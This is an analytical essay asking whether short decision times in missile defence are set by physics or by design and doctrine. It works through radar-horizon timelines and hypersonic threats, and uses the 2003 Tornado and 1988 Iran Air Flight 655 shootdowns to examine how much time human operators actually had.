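# Are short decision times in missile defence set by physics or by design and doctrine?

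## What an engagement timeline is and what the dispute is about

Air and missile defences are weapons that find aircraft, drones, missiles or shells in flight and try to destroy them before they arrive. They guard ships, bases, cities and troops. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that at least 89 states operate them. A typical system has radars, a command module with the computers and the crew's consoles, and launchers that fire missiles called interceptors. Some short-range systems use a rapid-firing gun instead of interceptors.

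Missile defence crews often have seconds, or at best a few minutes, to decide whether to fire, and this is the usual reason for handing the decision to a machine. There is little to dispute if the shortage of time follows from the speed of modern missiles. But if it follows from where a navy sends its ships, which radars it buys and what orders it gives, then "there is no time for a human" describes a policy, and whether that policy is good is open to debate.

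### From detection to interception

An engagement timeline is the sequence of seven steps from the moment a sensor could first detect a threat to the threat's interception or impact, with the time each step takes.

The radar first detects an object by receiving an echo strong enough to stand out from the background. The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, course, speed and height. Identification follows, using evidence such as how the object flies, whether it keeps to a civil air route, and whether it answers IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The decision to fire depends on that evidence and on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what a force may fire. If several threats arrive together, a person or a computer must also rank them. After launch,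 the interceptor flies to meet the threat. The last step is to assess whether it worked and whether there is time for another shot.

Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard air defence system, can do nearly all of this without human help. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes the process. Before a deployment, the crew writes "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort tracks by position, course, speed, IFF reply and type. When a track fits the pattern of an incoming missile, the computer works out how to hit it, selects a weapon and can launch. The crew therefore does part of the identifying before the ship sails, by writing the rules.

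The crew can exercise judgement during only part of the timeline. They cannot judge an object before there is a track, and because an interceptor needs time to reach its target, there is a last useful launch, the latest moment at which a missile can leave the ship and still stop the threat. The decision time is the interval between the track forming and the last useful launch. It is shorter when the threat is faster, the radar detects it later, the computer takes longer to form a track, or the interceptor takes longer to launch. Time is more useful to the crew during identification, when waiting can bring new evidence (the aircraft keeps climbing, or it answers a radio call), than during the interceptor's flight, when they can do little except watch.

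### Who does what

The table shows how the work divides under three arrangements.

| Step | A human approves every shot | A human can only stop the machine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar | Radar | Radar |
| Track | Software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Software proposes, crew checks | Software, with the crew watching | Software, by stored criteria |
| Decide | Crew | Software, unless the crew objects in time | Software, by stored criteria |
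| Launch | Launcher, on the crew's order | Launcher, on the software's order | Launcher, on the software's order |
| Intercept | Interceptor and radar | Interceptor and radar | Interceptor and radar |
| Assess | Crew, from sensor data | Software, with the crew watching | Software |

Machines carry out most of the steps even in the first column, and the dispute is about identification, the decision and, if there is time for a second shot, assessment. People are still involved in the last column, because someone set the criteria and switched the system on.

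The common names for these arrangements are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the loop image helpful for simpler, linear systems, and a single engagement is close to one. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use an older pair of terms, management by consent and management by exception, which make clear what happens when an operator does not respond. If the operator freezes or is busy with another screen, the system holds fire under management by consent and fires under management by exception.

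Sources use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Bode and Watts adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. From most human control to least, a person deliberates about a specific target, picks from a list that a program suggests, approves a target that the program has selected, has a limited time to veto that target, or takes no part. Bode and Watts count approval of a machine-selected target as "on the loop", whereas Montgomery counts a system that needs an operator's permission to fire as "in the loop". The phrase "human in the loop" therefore does not by itself show how much a person decides. Bode and Watts add that approval and veto can differ little in practice, because an operator with a few seconds to approve the screen's recommendation exercises about as much judgement as one with a few seconds to veto it.

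A system's technical abilities also do not show how its crew runs it. Aegis can fire with a human only supervising, but Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately interrupts the process before launch, through both the doctrine statements and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the launchers.

### The argument from speed

Montgomery thinks this break has become dangerous. The paper argues that policy-makers who insisted on human judgement made "outdated assumptions about the availability of time", because newer weapons have shortened the interval between detection and impact. The paper opens with a fictional scene in which an American destroyer passes within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, with Aegis set to require an operator's permission to fire. Anti-ship missiles approach at three times the speed of sound. Fewer than five seconds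 remain when the crew sounds the general alarm, and the ship launches its own missiles too late.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 essay by the analyst Jacqueline Viteznik for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues more directly that physics sets decision times, and for a narrower class of weapons. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles defeat rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds, and other systems shoot down artillery and mortar rounds within seconds of radar detection. Viteznik writes that the engagement window in these cases is "a function of physics, not doctrine". She treats them as an exception, and her main proposal is a compulsory pause of at least five seconds before a machine-recommended attack on people or on platforms such as ships and aircraft. *Hands on the Trigger*, her April 2026 report for ARI, likewise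 finds that armed forces can keep meaningful human control without giving up tactical speed. ARI therefore accepts the argument from speed for projectiles already in flight but rejects it for much else.

Officials make the claim more broadly. Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that with present speeds and reaction times "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". They also quote John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for many years on the US Army's Patriot system, as saying that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and allows too little time for a person to take part directly. I think Hawley's view carries more weight here than Hill's, because he is a persistent critic of how the Army automated Patriot.

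### The argument from choice

Bode and Watts argue that further automation is less desirable and less inevitable than people generally assume. They draw on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems for last-ditch defence, eleven cover a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. They trace how upgrades moved one task after another from crews to software, until operators were supervising weapons they had once controlled. They call human control "meaningless" when the operator lacks the understanding, the view of the situation or the time to question the system's recommendations. They also argue that the professed need for faster reactions worked like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it created the pressure to automate.

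Bode and Watts report a response time of around six seconds for many of the close-in systems, a widely circulated figure that is easy to misread. They ask how a person could deliberate and abort in that interval. In their catalogue, though, response time means how long the system can take from detection to engagement in automatic mode. The threat may take much longer to arrive. If a missile is forty seconds away and the system needs six to respond, the system's speed gives the crew more time to think. Six seconds becomes the human limit only once somebody has selected a mode in which the system fires without waiting for the crew, which rather helps Bode and Watts's case. The figures come from open sources, including manufacturers' publicity, and they call their entries indicative.

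The catalogue shows that people chose automation step by step, but it cannot show that other choices would have kept ships afloat. In the history that Bode and Watts tell, speed was also a reason for automation. The American Phalanx gun system entered service in 1980, after Egyptian boats had sunk an Israeli destroyer with low-flying missiles in 1967. Bode and Watts's stronger evidence for choice comes from details of past shootdowns. In one case, designers had meant a ship's long-range radar to give more time for judgement, but that advantage disappeared when the ship operated close to an airfield.

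In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay from 2023 or later, Hagerott challenges the thinking behind military automation, calling its course "a human choice, not fated nor inevitable". Hagerott is chancellor of the North Dakota University System and was once a combat systems officer on an Aegis ship. Hagerott traces automation to American military thinkers of the 1970s and 1980s who prized speed above all else, especially John Boyd, a fighter pilot who taught that the side with the faster cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting would win. Hagerott's main worry is hacking, because an enemy who corrupts networked software can disable a whole force at once, which nobody can do to its human operators. But Hagerott concedes that speed will most likely remain a necessity on "the high-speed missile battlefield".

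The two camps thus disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hagerott accepts automation against fast missiles, and ARI wants a human pause when the target is a person or a platform. The remaining dispute is over how short decision times have to be.

A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second near sea level, so it would cross the 12 nautical miles in Montgomery's scene in roughly 22 seconds. From five times as far away, the same missile would need nearly two minutes, although the ship could use the extra time only if its sensors detected the missile early enough. The short flight time in the scene depends on both the missile's speed and the ship's mission, which required it to sail close to the launchers to contest China's claims.

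The same paper compares Aegis with Patriot. Both date from the late 1960s and process tracks in nearly identical ways, yet the Navy required human approval while the Army, in Iraq in 2003, let Patriot fire under supervision. Montgomery explains the difference by the Army's narrower and better-known threat, the danger that a stray naval missile could start a wider conflict, and the Navy's tradition of holding the commanding officer responsible for every shot. These reasons concern risk and responsibility, so speed alone did not determine whether each service required human approval.

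### Three meanings of "no time"

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three different questions as one.

A grenade fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second, which is too short for a considered human decision, however much is spent on the defence. But that limit depends on the distance. Anyone who says that physics fixes the decision time is taking the positions of attacker and defender as given, which is reasonable for a tank in a street but less obviously so for a ship on a peacetime patrol.

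Other limits are fixed only for a system that already exists. A captain at sea cannot mount the radar higher or extend the interceptors' range, and a Patriot crew works with software that, in Hawley's description, offers few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. The crew has to work within these limits, but the ministry that orders the next system can specify different ones.

Some ways of gaining time are possible but expensive or risky. A fleet can stay farther away, keep a radar aircraft overhead, or hold its fire until someone has looked again. These choices could require more money, force the fleet to abandon its mission, or let missiles get through. An officer who says there is no time in such a case means that the extra time is not worth those consequences. That may well be right, but it needs an argument that weighs the consequences against the benefit of more time.

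Both sides mix these meanings. Montgomery writes that the human in the loop "should not, and cannot" be the safeguard against a machine's uncertainty, which is both a recommendation and a claim about what is possible. Hagerott calls automation a choice, but also describes how early technical decisions bind those who come later, so a crew today may have no choice because of what planners chose in the 1970s.

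### How to judge a claim that there is no time

1. Pin down the case: which threat, at what speed, from what distance, against what. "Hypersonic missiles" is not yet a case.
2. Write out the timeline from the first possible detection to the last useful launch, with a number and a source for every step. Check whether a quoted figure is the flight time of the threat or the response time of the machine.
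3. Establish what the human is supposed to do. There may be too little time to approve each shot and enough to veto one. There may also be no time for either, but ample time beforehand for a commander to approve the conditions under which the system fires.
4. Compare the decision time with what a person needs for that particular task.
5. Sort the numbers by what sets them: nature, the equipment, or orders. Then change the last two kinds one at a time (a higher sensor, a greater distance, another layer of defence, a different rule) and see how many seconds each change yields.
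6. Put a price on each change, and count the missiles that would get through because a crew waited as well as the airliners and friendly aircraft that a hasty shot would destroy.
7. Ask what an adversary who knows about the change would do next, and work out the timeline again.

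## Calculating the time that speed and geometry allow

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, but the Earth's surface curves. A sea-skimming missile flies only a few metres above the water, so a ship's radar cannot detect it until it is fairly close. The distance at which it comes into view is the radar horizon. For a ship that relies on its own radar, the engagement timeline cannot begin until the missile crosses that horizon.

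### The radar horizon

The usual approximation is

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the radar horizon in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar above the sea and h₂ is the height of the missile, both in metres.

The formula comes from Pythagoras' theorem, applied to a ray that leaves the radar, grazes the sea and continues up to the missile. The distance from a height h to the grazing point is very nearly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The formula has two square roots because it adds the distances from the radar and the missile to that point. With the true radius of 6,371 km, the factor in front would be 3.57. But the air thins with height, which normally bends radio waves slightly downwards, so a radar can detect objects slightly beyond the geometric horizon. Engineers allow for this by using a radius one third larger, which raises the factor to 4.12. The Naval Air Warfare Center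 Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997) gives the same formula in feet and nautical miles.

Published figures agree with the formula. Rumbaugh and Karako (2021), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the horizon of a sensor 10 feet off the ground at about 25 nautical miles for a target at 300 feet, and the formula gives 25.2. With the sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet, they get 144 nautical miles, which is why raised radars are attractive. Roe, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gives about 20 nautical miles for low flyers, which matches the formula when radar and target are both at about 20 metres.

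The formula's main weakness is its treatment of the atmosphere. Emch, in *Fleet Air Defense and Technology*, a 1990 survey from the same laboratory, notes that the range at which a given radar detects a low flyer depends heavily on refraction, which changes with the hour, the season and the place. On some days the radar detects targets much farther away than the formula predicts, and on others not as far. The formula also gives only the distance at which detection becomes possible, and a missile with a weak echo, or one in front of a cluttered coastline, may be detected later.

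### The base case

The base case has one ship and one sea-skimming missile, with round, plausible numbers that don't describe any real system. The radar is 20 metres above the sea. The missile flies at a height of 5 metres and a speed of 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The ship's equipment takes 10 seconds to detect the missile and form a track, and another 5 to process the order and launch the interceptor.

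1. The square roots of 20 and 5 are 4.47 and 2.24. They add up to 6.71, and multiplying by 4.12 gives a horizon of 27.6 km.
2. At 290 metres a second the missile covers 27.6 km in about 95 seconds. That is the whole flight time from horizon to ship.
3. It reaches the 5 km line after covering 22.6 km, which takes 78 seconds.
4. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly 5 km. The last useful launch therefore comes 72.5 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon, when the missile is still 6.6 km away.
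5. The equipment uses 15 of those seconds. The decision time is what remains, about 57 seconds.

Written as one line, with m for the minimum interception distance, v for the missile's speed, u for the interceptor's and M for the machine time:

decision time = (d − m)/v − m/u − M

If the missile instead flies at 1,020 metres a second, about Mach 3, and nothing else changes, it reaches the 5 km line after 22.2 seconds. Subtracting 5.6 seconds for the interceptor and 15 for the equipment leaves a decision time of 1.6 seconds, or about 2.

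The missile has become three and a half times as fast, but the decision time has shrunk by a factor of 35, because the interceptor's flight and the machine time take 20.6 seconds whatever the missile's speed. That is about a quarter of the 78 seconds available against the slower missile and nearly all of the 22 seconds available against the faster one. At about 1,100 metres a second, the crew has no time left to decide. Whitely, also of the Johns Hopkins laboratory, describes a ship in this situation, which must detect small, fast raids just as they cross the horizon and rely on automated processes to select and fire its weapons.

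Using the 57 seconds also brings the interception closer to the ship. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* works through a similar timeline, but assumes that the ship fires as soon as it can, after a reaction time of 10 seconds, and calculates how far out the interception happens. With a Mach 1 interceptor and detection at 56 km, a Mach 1 missile is intercepted at about 26 km and a Mach 3 missile at about 11 km. The same calculation for the base case puts the earliest interception at 17.6 km. Each second the crew then spends deciding brings the interception about 220 metres closer, so if they use all the decision time, it happens at 5 km and leaves no room for a second shot.

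### Who sets each number

Of the factors in this calculation, only the size of the Earth and the state of the air are natural. The attacker chooses the missile's speed and height, how well it reflects radar, and how many arrive at once. The defender chooses the height of the radar, the speed of the interceptor and the time its machines take. The defender also determines, by how close it sails, whether the attacker has to launch from beyond the horizon.

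The 5 km limit is set partly by physics and partly by design. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article by Ousborne, explains that very close interceptions risk damage from debris, because the wreckage of a fast missile keeps moving towards the ship. The limit must be larger for a heavier or faster missile, but it can be smaller if the ship is better protected.

The table changes one number at a time. The machine time of 8 seconds comes from a hypothetical surface-to-air system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998). The faster interceptor flies at Mach 4, roughly the speed that *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) gives for the US Navy's SM-2 and SM-6.

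| Change to the base case | Set by | Decision time at 290 m/s | Decision time at 1,020 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 57 s | 2 s |
| Air that does not bend the waves | Nature | 45 s | None |
| Missile at 2 m | Attacker | 46 s | None |
| Missile at 10 m | Attacker | 71 s | 5 s |
| Launch from 12 nautical miles | Both | 39 s | None |
| Interceptor at 1,360 m/s | Defender | 59 s | 4 s |
| Machine time of 8 s | Defender | 64 s | 9 s |
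| Interception as close as 2 km | Mostly defender | 71 s | 8 s |
| The last three together | Mostly defender | 79 s | 16 s |

Each of these changes determines whether a person can take part against the faster missile, but not against the slower one. A change in the weather can eliminate the crew's 2 seconds, and better equipment could extend them to 16, so the figure applies only to this ship in these conditions. The firmer limit is the 27 seconds a Mach 3 missile takes to fly from the horizon to the ship. Better computers or interceptors cannot give the crew more time than that; the defender would have to detect the missile sooner.

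Making the interceptor 50% faster gains only about 2 seconds, because it has just 5 km to fly. The main benefit of the extra speed is that the earliest interception can happen farther out, which is what Boord and Hoffman measure. Saving seven seconds in the electronics gives the crew seven more seconds to decide.

The row for 12 nautical miles (22 km) matches the distance in Montgomery's fictional scene off Fiery Cross Reef. This is inside the base-case horizon, so a missile fired from the reef would be within the ship's detection range from launch. With the base-case equipment, a Mach 3 missile fired from there gets through before any human decision could matter, so Montgomery's conclusion is right for that ship in that place.

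### Several missiles at once

Saturation occurs when more threats arrive at once than the defence or its operators can handle one by one. Suppose eight of the slower missiles cross the horizon together and one person judges them in turn. The person has the same 57 seconds for all of them, or about 7 seconds each. With Mach 3 missiles, the person would have a fifth of a second for each.

The time an operator has for each missile depends heavily on how far apart the missiles arrive. Boord and Hoffman distinguish a stream raid, in which missiles follow one another along the same path, from an azimuth raid, in which they converge from different directions and arrive together. They consider the azimuth raid the worst case for the timeline. If the eight missiles of the base case came 10 seconds apart, the last would cross the horizon 70 seconds after the first, and the operator would have about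 16 seconds for each. An attacker has good reason to avoid such spacing. Ousborne reported in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could arrive almost simultaneously by flying through preset waypoints or adjusting their thrust.

Dividing the time by eight is a harsh assumption, though. When eight objects skim the sea at the same speed towards the same ship, an officer who has recognised the first can recognise the rest much faster. The division is fairer near a coast, where one of the eight tracks might be an airliner or a friendly helicopter and the crew has to find out which. Extra operators would also help, but only as far as the equipment allows. Ousborne points out that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships have few fire control channels, the radar links that guide interceptors to their targets, so a ship may be unable to shoot at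 eight missiles even when its crew has judged all eight correctly.

### Slower and faster threats

The next table gives the time from detection to impact for the base case and other threats, without subtracting the time that machines and interceptors need. Rows with an asterisk use assumed round numbers.

| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade* | 200 m/s | 100 m | 0.5 s |
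| Short-range rocket* | 400 m/s | 10 km | 25 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, Mach 3* | 1,020 m/s | 27.6 km | 27 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, subsonic* | 290 m/s | 27.6 km | 95 s |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Mach 5 to 10 | 400 km | 2 to 4½ min |
| One-way attack drone* | 50 m/s | 10 km | 3 min 20 s |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About Mach 20 | Launch, by satellite | 30 min |

Slower objects do not always leave a crew more time. A one-way attack drone, a small propeller aircraft that flies into its target and explodes, is the slowest object in the table and leaves several minutes. A drone flying at 100 metres would cross the horizon of a radar mounted 20 metres up at a distance of about 60 km, 20 minutes before arrival. The table uses an assumed detection range of only 10 km because small drones return weak echoes. Boord and Hoffman explain that the echo weakens with the fourth power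 of distance, so a radar needs 16 times the power to detect the same object twice as far away. Large numbers of drones are a harder problem, because a lone operator facing twenty at once is back to 10 seconds for each.

Short-range rockets leave much less time, but they are easier to judge. Once a rocket's motor has burnt out, a computer can predict from its path where it will land, and that path is unlike an airliner's. The operator has little to add beyond deciding whether to use an interceptor to defend that place.

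A hypersonic glide vehicle is faster than a Mach 3 sea-skimming missile, but it leaves a defender far more decision time than a ship has against the sea-skimmer, because it flies high enough for radar to detect it from much farther away. A rocket accelerates the vehicle to more than five times the speed of sound, and it then glides without power through the upper atmosphere, manoeuvring as it goes. Wright and Tracy expect gliders with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres to fly at 30 to 40 km altitude, where ground radars could detect them from about 400 km. A glider covers that distance in about four and a half minutes at Mach 5 and a little over two at Mach 10. Wright and Tracy estimate that the newest Patriot missile flies at 1.8 km a second. If it intercepts the glider 30 km from the battery, and machine time takes the usual 15 seconds, the decision time is between one and a half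 and three and a half minutes.

A crew with minutes to decide might still have no interceptor fast enough to stop the target. Wright and Tracy calculate that an interceptor must be at least about as fast as a manoeuvring target to catch it reliably. A glider that begins its final dive above roughly Mach 10 would stay too fast for the newest Patriot during most of the dive, and current ship-based interceptors may be too slow even for less capable gliders.

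A ship's defences can use only the part of a missile's flight that comes after detection. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) compares a cruise missile, which might take up to an hour to reach a ship from several hundred miles away, with a hypersonic one, which takes ten minutes or less. From these flight times, measured from launch, it concludes that the ship's defences have a fifth of the time against the hypersonic missile. That fivefold loss applies to a ship with aircraft or other sensors that watch the missile for most of its flight. A ship with only its own radar cannot use the hour, because it first sees a low cruise missile about a minute and a half before impact.

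### Do glide vehicles arrive sooner than ballistic missiles?

Much of the discussion of shrinking decision times concerns hypersonic weapons. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015), James Acton had estimated that vehicle's aerodynamic properties from the test data, and Tracy and Wright built on his estimates. They modelled the glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass on identical rockets, so the two differed mainly in their flight paths.

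The glider takes a lower and shorter path than a ballistic warhead, which saves time, but drag slows it. In the simulation it starts gliding about ten minutes after launch at 6.1 km a second. A glider that starts at 6 km a second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km. The ballistic warhead climbs above the air and hardly slows until the end of its flight. It arrives somewhat later than the glider on a minimum-energy trajectory, the high arc that reaches a given distance with the least fuel, but sooner on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and needs more energy. For a flight from Russia to the United States, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021) gives the result as 25 minutes for the glider and 30 for a ballistic missile on a minimum-energy trajectory.

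Tracy and Wright treat warning time separately from flight time. Ground radar detects a glider later than a ballistic warhead because the glider flies lower. Satellites with infrared sensors can detect the launch of either, and they can also track the glider itself, whose skin reaches well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright compared the glider's calculated glow with the sensitivity of American warning satellites. If a glider starts at 6 km a second, the older satellites would detect it for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer ones would detect it for nearly the whole glide. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully. That holds for the United States and Russia, which have such satellites, but a country that depends on ground radar does lose time.

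Michael White, then the Pentagon's principal director for hypersonics, accepted the calculation of intercontinental flight times in the Breaking Defense article but called flight time over that distance "not the relevant metric". American gliders are conventional weapons for regional wars, where they would supplement bombers and subsonic cruise missiles by attacking the most important and best-defended targets. A strike that now takes two hours or more would take 10 to 20 minutes, too little time for an enemy to move its launchers and command posts.

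White's second objection, which bears more directly on decision time, is that detecting a hot object by satellite does not tell the defender where it is going. Gravity alone determines a ballistic warhead's path after its motor stops, so a computer can work out the target early, whereas a glider can turn. Tracy and Wright partly account for this, estimating that a glider could still travel up to 200 km to either side and 400 km forward after it becomes too cool for the newer satellites to detect. That leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania under threat. A national leader who needs to know only that an attack is under way has most of half an hour, but the commander of an air base inside that area may not learn that the base is the target until the last few minutes.

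Critics also told Breaking Defense that the HTV-2 is a poor guide to newer designs. Tracy answered that nobody had published evidence of better performance. An unnamed defence official replied that Russia and China had better information than two outside scientists and had chosen to invest heavily. Their investment may be a reason to think gliders are useful, but it isn't evidence that they arrive sooner.

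In their 2023 paper, Wright and Tracy turned to the regional distances that White had called the relevant ones. They compared gliders with ballistic missiles that fly somewhat flattened paths and carry warheads that can manoeuvre as they re-enter the atmosphere. A glider that ends its glide at Mach 5 takes about 20% longer than such a warhead over 1,000 km and about 30% longer over 2,000 to 3,000 km. A faster glider takes less time, but beyond 2,000 km it still arrives later than the warhead. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* also treats the two as competing options for the same missions. It estimates that hypersonic missiles would take roughly 15 to 30 minutes to fly thousands of kilometres and would cost a third more than the ballistic missiles.

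White and the two physicists are therefore both right about their own comparison. A regional glider arrives far sooner than a subsonic cruise missile and no sooner than a good ballistic missile of the same range. For a defender already within reach of ballistic missiles, the short timeline is decades old. (Only a defence that tries to hit either weapon while its rocket burns, which for these regional missiles lasts about a minute and a half, faces a much tighter limit.)

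### Active protection of vehicles

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles are at the other end of the scale. Small radars or other sensors on the hull detect a grenade or an anti-tank missile, a computer checks whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a charge or a spray of fragments to destroy it a few metres from the vehicle.

By the same base-case calculation, the grenade in the table reaches a point 10 metres from the vehicle after 0.45 seconds. Even if the equipment took no time, the crew would have less than half a second to notice the warning, understand it and press a button. In practice, the computer needs part of that interval and has to time the shot to within milliseconds, because the grenade moves 2 metres in a hundredth of a second.

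The defender cannot gain much time either. The crew would have 10 seconds only if the attacker fired from 2 km away, which is beyond the range of a shoulder-fired grenade launcher. A guided missile fired from that distance might allow several seconds, but only if the vehicle's sensors detected it at launch. Even then, the crew would have nothing to deliberate about, because a small object closing on a tank at hundreds of metres a second is almost certainly a weapon. The important human decision comes earlier, when the commander switches the system on. The main risk is to soldiers or civilians standing near the vehicle when the system's charge goes off, and the commander can look for them before the shooting starts.

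## Where the time went in past engagements

The base case leaves a crew 57 seconds to decide about a subsonic missile. Investigations of real engagements show whether crews had that much time and how they used it. A timeline rebuilt from an investigation should establish how long the crew could have waited before the last useful launch, how long they took, and what took up that time. Few published accounts include all of this, and many give a number of seconds without stating when the count begins.

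Recorded data are a better guide than memory. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and several of its crew later testified that the aircraft had been descending. The ship's data tapes show that it climbed the whole way. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) bases its chronology on the tapes, which also logged the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral Fogarty, the Navy's investigator, called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes.

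When a crew fires at something harmless, such as an airliner, the time available is harder to define because there was no real attack to stop. It has to be worked out from the weapon the crew believed they were facing, and it changes if they were wrong about what that weapon could do.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, days into the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

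The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). That is almost the same as the decision time in the base case. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The pilot had only just begun the descent towards the airfield. The summary gives no figure for how much of the minute the crew used.

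Engaging early makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile, since a crew that waits gives up the chance of a second shot and lets the missile come closer. The board nevertheless counted both the firing doctrine and the training among the causes. The other causes it listed had little to do with speed:

- The criteria in the computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The board wanted much tighter ones, based on what Iraq was known to have.
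- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.
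- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries stood.

The board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement on its own. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the engagement had no single cause.

ARI's 2026 essay gives a much shorter time for the same event. It says the operator had "less than ten seconds from target detection to kinetic contact", which was too short for a trained person to override the machine. This contradicts the board if it means the crew had only ten seconds available. The two accounts could be compatible if ten seconds is how long the episode took from detection to impact, but only if the crew fired almost at once and left most of the board's minute unused. That would be evidence about training, and it would undercut the lesson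 ARI draws.

The board's figure of about one minute deserves more weight than ARI's ten seconds, for which ARI cites no source. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, statements from British and American witnesses, and the cooperation of a parallel US Army investigation. Its figure is still rounded, and the six-page summary in which it appears does not give the minute's starting point. But an error large enough to turn ten seconds into sixty seems unlikely. The difference also matters for ARI's proposed compulsory five-second pause. In a one-minute window, the pause would have helped only if the Tornado's path had changed enough during those five seconds.

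The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the whole campaign. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the panel counted eight successes and one probable success. But during the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which never came. It recommended more oversight and control by operators.

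Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18 in that war and killed the pilot. In another incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The panel blamed the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the weak links between air defence units. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, explains that in the F/A-18 case several Patriot radars following the same aircraft produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. It also cites the British board's figure of one minute as evidence of how little time a Patriot crew has. But whether a minute is short depends on what the crew can find out in it, and the crew in the British case had a failed IFF and a poor link to anyone who knew where the friendly aircraft were.

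### Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The table follows Fogarty's chronology, with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | The aircraft | The rest of the ship's business |
|---|---|---|---|
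| 06:47 | 47 | Radar detects it just after take-off | The gunfight began four minutes earlier |
| 06:48 | 44 | The crew looks for it in the airline schedule | The crew questions an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west |
| 06:49 | 40 | First radio warning | Gunfire at a second group of boats |
| 06:50 | 34 | An operator reports an IFF code used by Iranian F-14 fighters | One of the two guns jams, and the ship turns hard at 30 knots |
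| 06:51 | 28 | The ship reports that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner | Gunfight continues |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain lets the 20-mile line pass | Gunfight continues |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | Operators report a descent, while the aircraft climbs past 11,000 feet | Gunfight continues |
| 06:54 | 12 to 8 | The captain gives the order, and two missiles destroy the aircraft | Gunfight continues until 07:03 |

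All 290 people on board died. Sources give several figures for the time the crew had, most of them correct for different starting points. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision. The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, counted from about the ten-mile mark and wrote in an endorsement attached to the report that the real decision window was under a minute. *Machine Failing* puts four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision, which does not fit Fogarty's chronology and appears to be the captain's figure with the wrong starting point.

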